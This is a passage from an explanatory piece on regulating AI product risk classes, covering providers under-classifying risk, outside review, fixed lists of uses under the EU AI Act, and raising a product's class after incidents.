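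Gasiola and colleagues advise regulators to ask for estimates under several interpretations, rather than use this or any other single method for every case, so that the reader can see how much the answer depends on the choice of interpretation. This would add some work for the provider, but much of it would be applying different formulas to the same data.

They argue from incentives and present no cases of providers who have done this. No one can yet measure how often it happens under the AI Act, since the duties for the listed uses do not start until December 2027. Risk hacking is also hard to distinguish from honest judgement, because two careful engineers can disagree about whether a safeguard makes a risk acceptable, and the one whose company benefits may be right. Still, a provider with several defensible estimates will probably choose the lowest fairly often if doing so saves money.

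### Having an outsider check the class

The most direct remedy for under-classification is to have someone outside the company review the class. This takes much less work than an outside evaluation of the whole product, because the reviewer needs to examine only the intended use, the worst plausible harm and the evidence for any safeguards that lower the class.

The reviewer can save more time by concentrating on the lowest class, because a product classed too low may hurt someone, which is worse than the testing time wasted on one classed too high. Suppose a company has 20 products in its lowest class and 4 of them should be higher. A reviewer who checks 5 of the 20 at random has about a 72% chance of finding at least one mistake, and the work takes ten days at two days per product. If the company had to reassess all 20 whenever the reviewer found a mistake, it would have a strong reason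 to classify them correctly from the start.

An outside reviewer is not necessarily independent. According to *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, AI developers usually decide whether to invite evaluators and may also pay them, which can create a conflict of interest. The paper proposes separating the organisation that pays from the one that evaluates. It also recommends that verifiers apply only the criteria that lawmakers set. Otherwise, verifiers could impose their own views about which risks matter or create work for themselves, since a firm that sells evaluations benefits when more products need one.

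Connecticut is trying a version of this division of labour. Under a law passed in May 2026, the state can choose up to five verification organisations to assess AI systems against its own risk standards. The pilot could show what such reviews cost and how often reviewers disagree with developers, but only if the state collects and publishes those figures.

### Fixing the class by a list of uses

A regulator could instead remove the provider's discretion and publish a list of uses with a class for each. Annex III would work this way without Article 6(3). A list is easy to apply and predictable, and a provider cannot get a lower class by adjusting a probability estimate. Two companies with the same kind of product would get the same class, which IEC 62304 does not guarantee.

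A list without exceptions would also cover some systems that can do little harm, such as the document checker when a caseworker reads every file. This would burden small companies most, because compliance costs do not shrink in proportion to sales. A list can also omit a dangerous use that nobody thought of. A regulator listing medical uses in 2020 would probably have left out companion chatbots sold as entertainment. The European Commission can add uses to Annex III, but it first has to show that a new use poses at least as much risk as those already there. Companies can sell a new kind of product for years while officials gather that evidence.

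Lists also work badly for general-purpose models, because the developer does not know most of the uses. They work well for companies that build products on those models, because those companies know what their products are for. This holds as long as the regulator looks at how people use a product as well as at its label.

### Raising the class after an incident

The class can also change when real use shows that it was wrong. If the clinic had put its reminder system in class A and a patient missed dialysis because of a wrong date, the clinic would have to move the system to a higher class and evaluate it again. This remedy does not require anyone to predict harm, and it adds no work for products that never cause trouble.

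Its main drawback is that someone may have to be hurt first. It is also slow if it depends on recalls. Ren and colleagues reported a median of 458 days, or about 15 months, from authorisation to recall. Lee and colleagues found that 108 of the 182 recalls were still unresolved when their study ended, 20 of them after more than three years. Near misses would give an earlier warning. In the dialysis example, the clinic could reopen the classification the first time staff caught a wrong date by phone, before any patient missed a treatment.

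A company that knows an incident will raise its product's class has less reason to look for incidents, so the rule needs a penalty for not looking. IEC 62304 puts software in class C by default, and a regulator could extend this by letting a product keep a low class only while its provider collects and reports data on how it performs. A small company might find this expensive, although for something like appointment reminders, checking a few hundred messages a month against the booking system would probably be enough.

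When releasing a model could cause irreversible harm, such as by helping people build biological weapons, reclassifying it afterwards would be too late. The developer would have to assign the right class before release, and an outside review at that stage would be worthwhile even if most reviews changed nothing.
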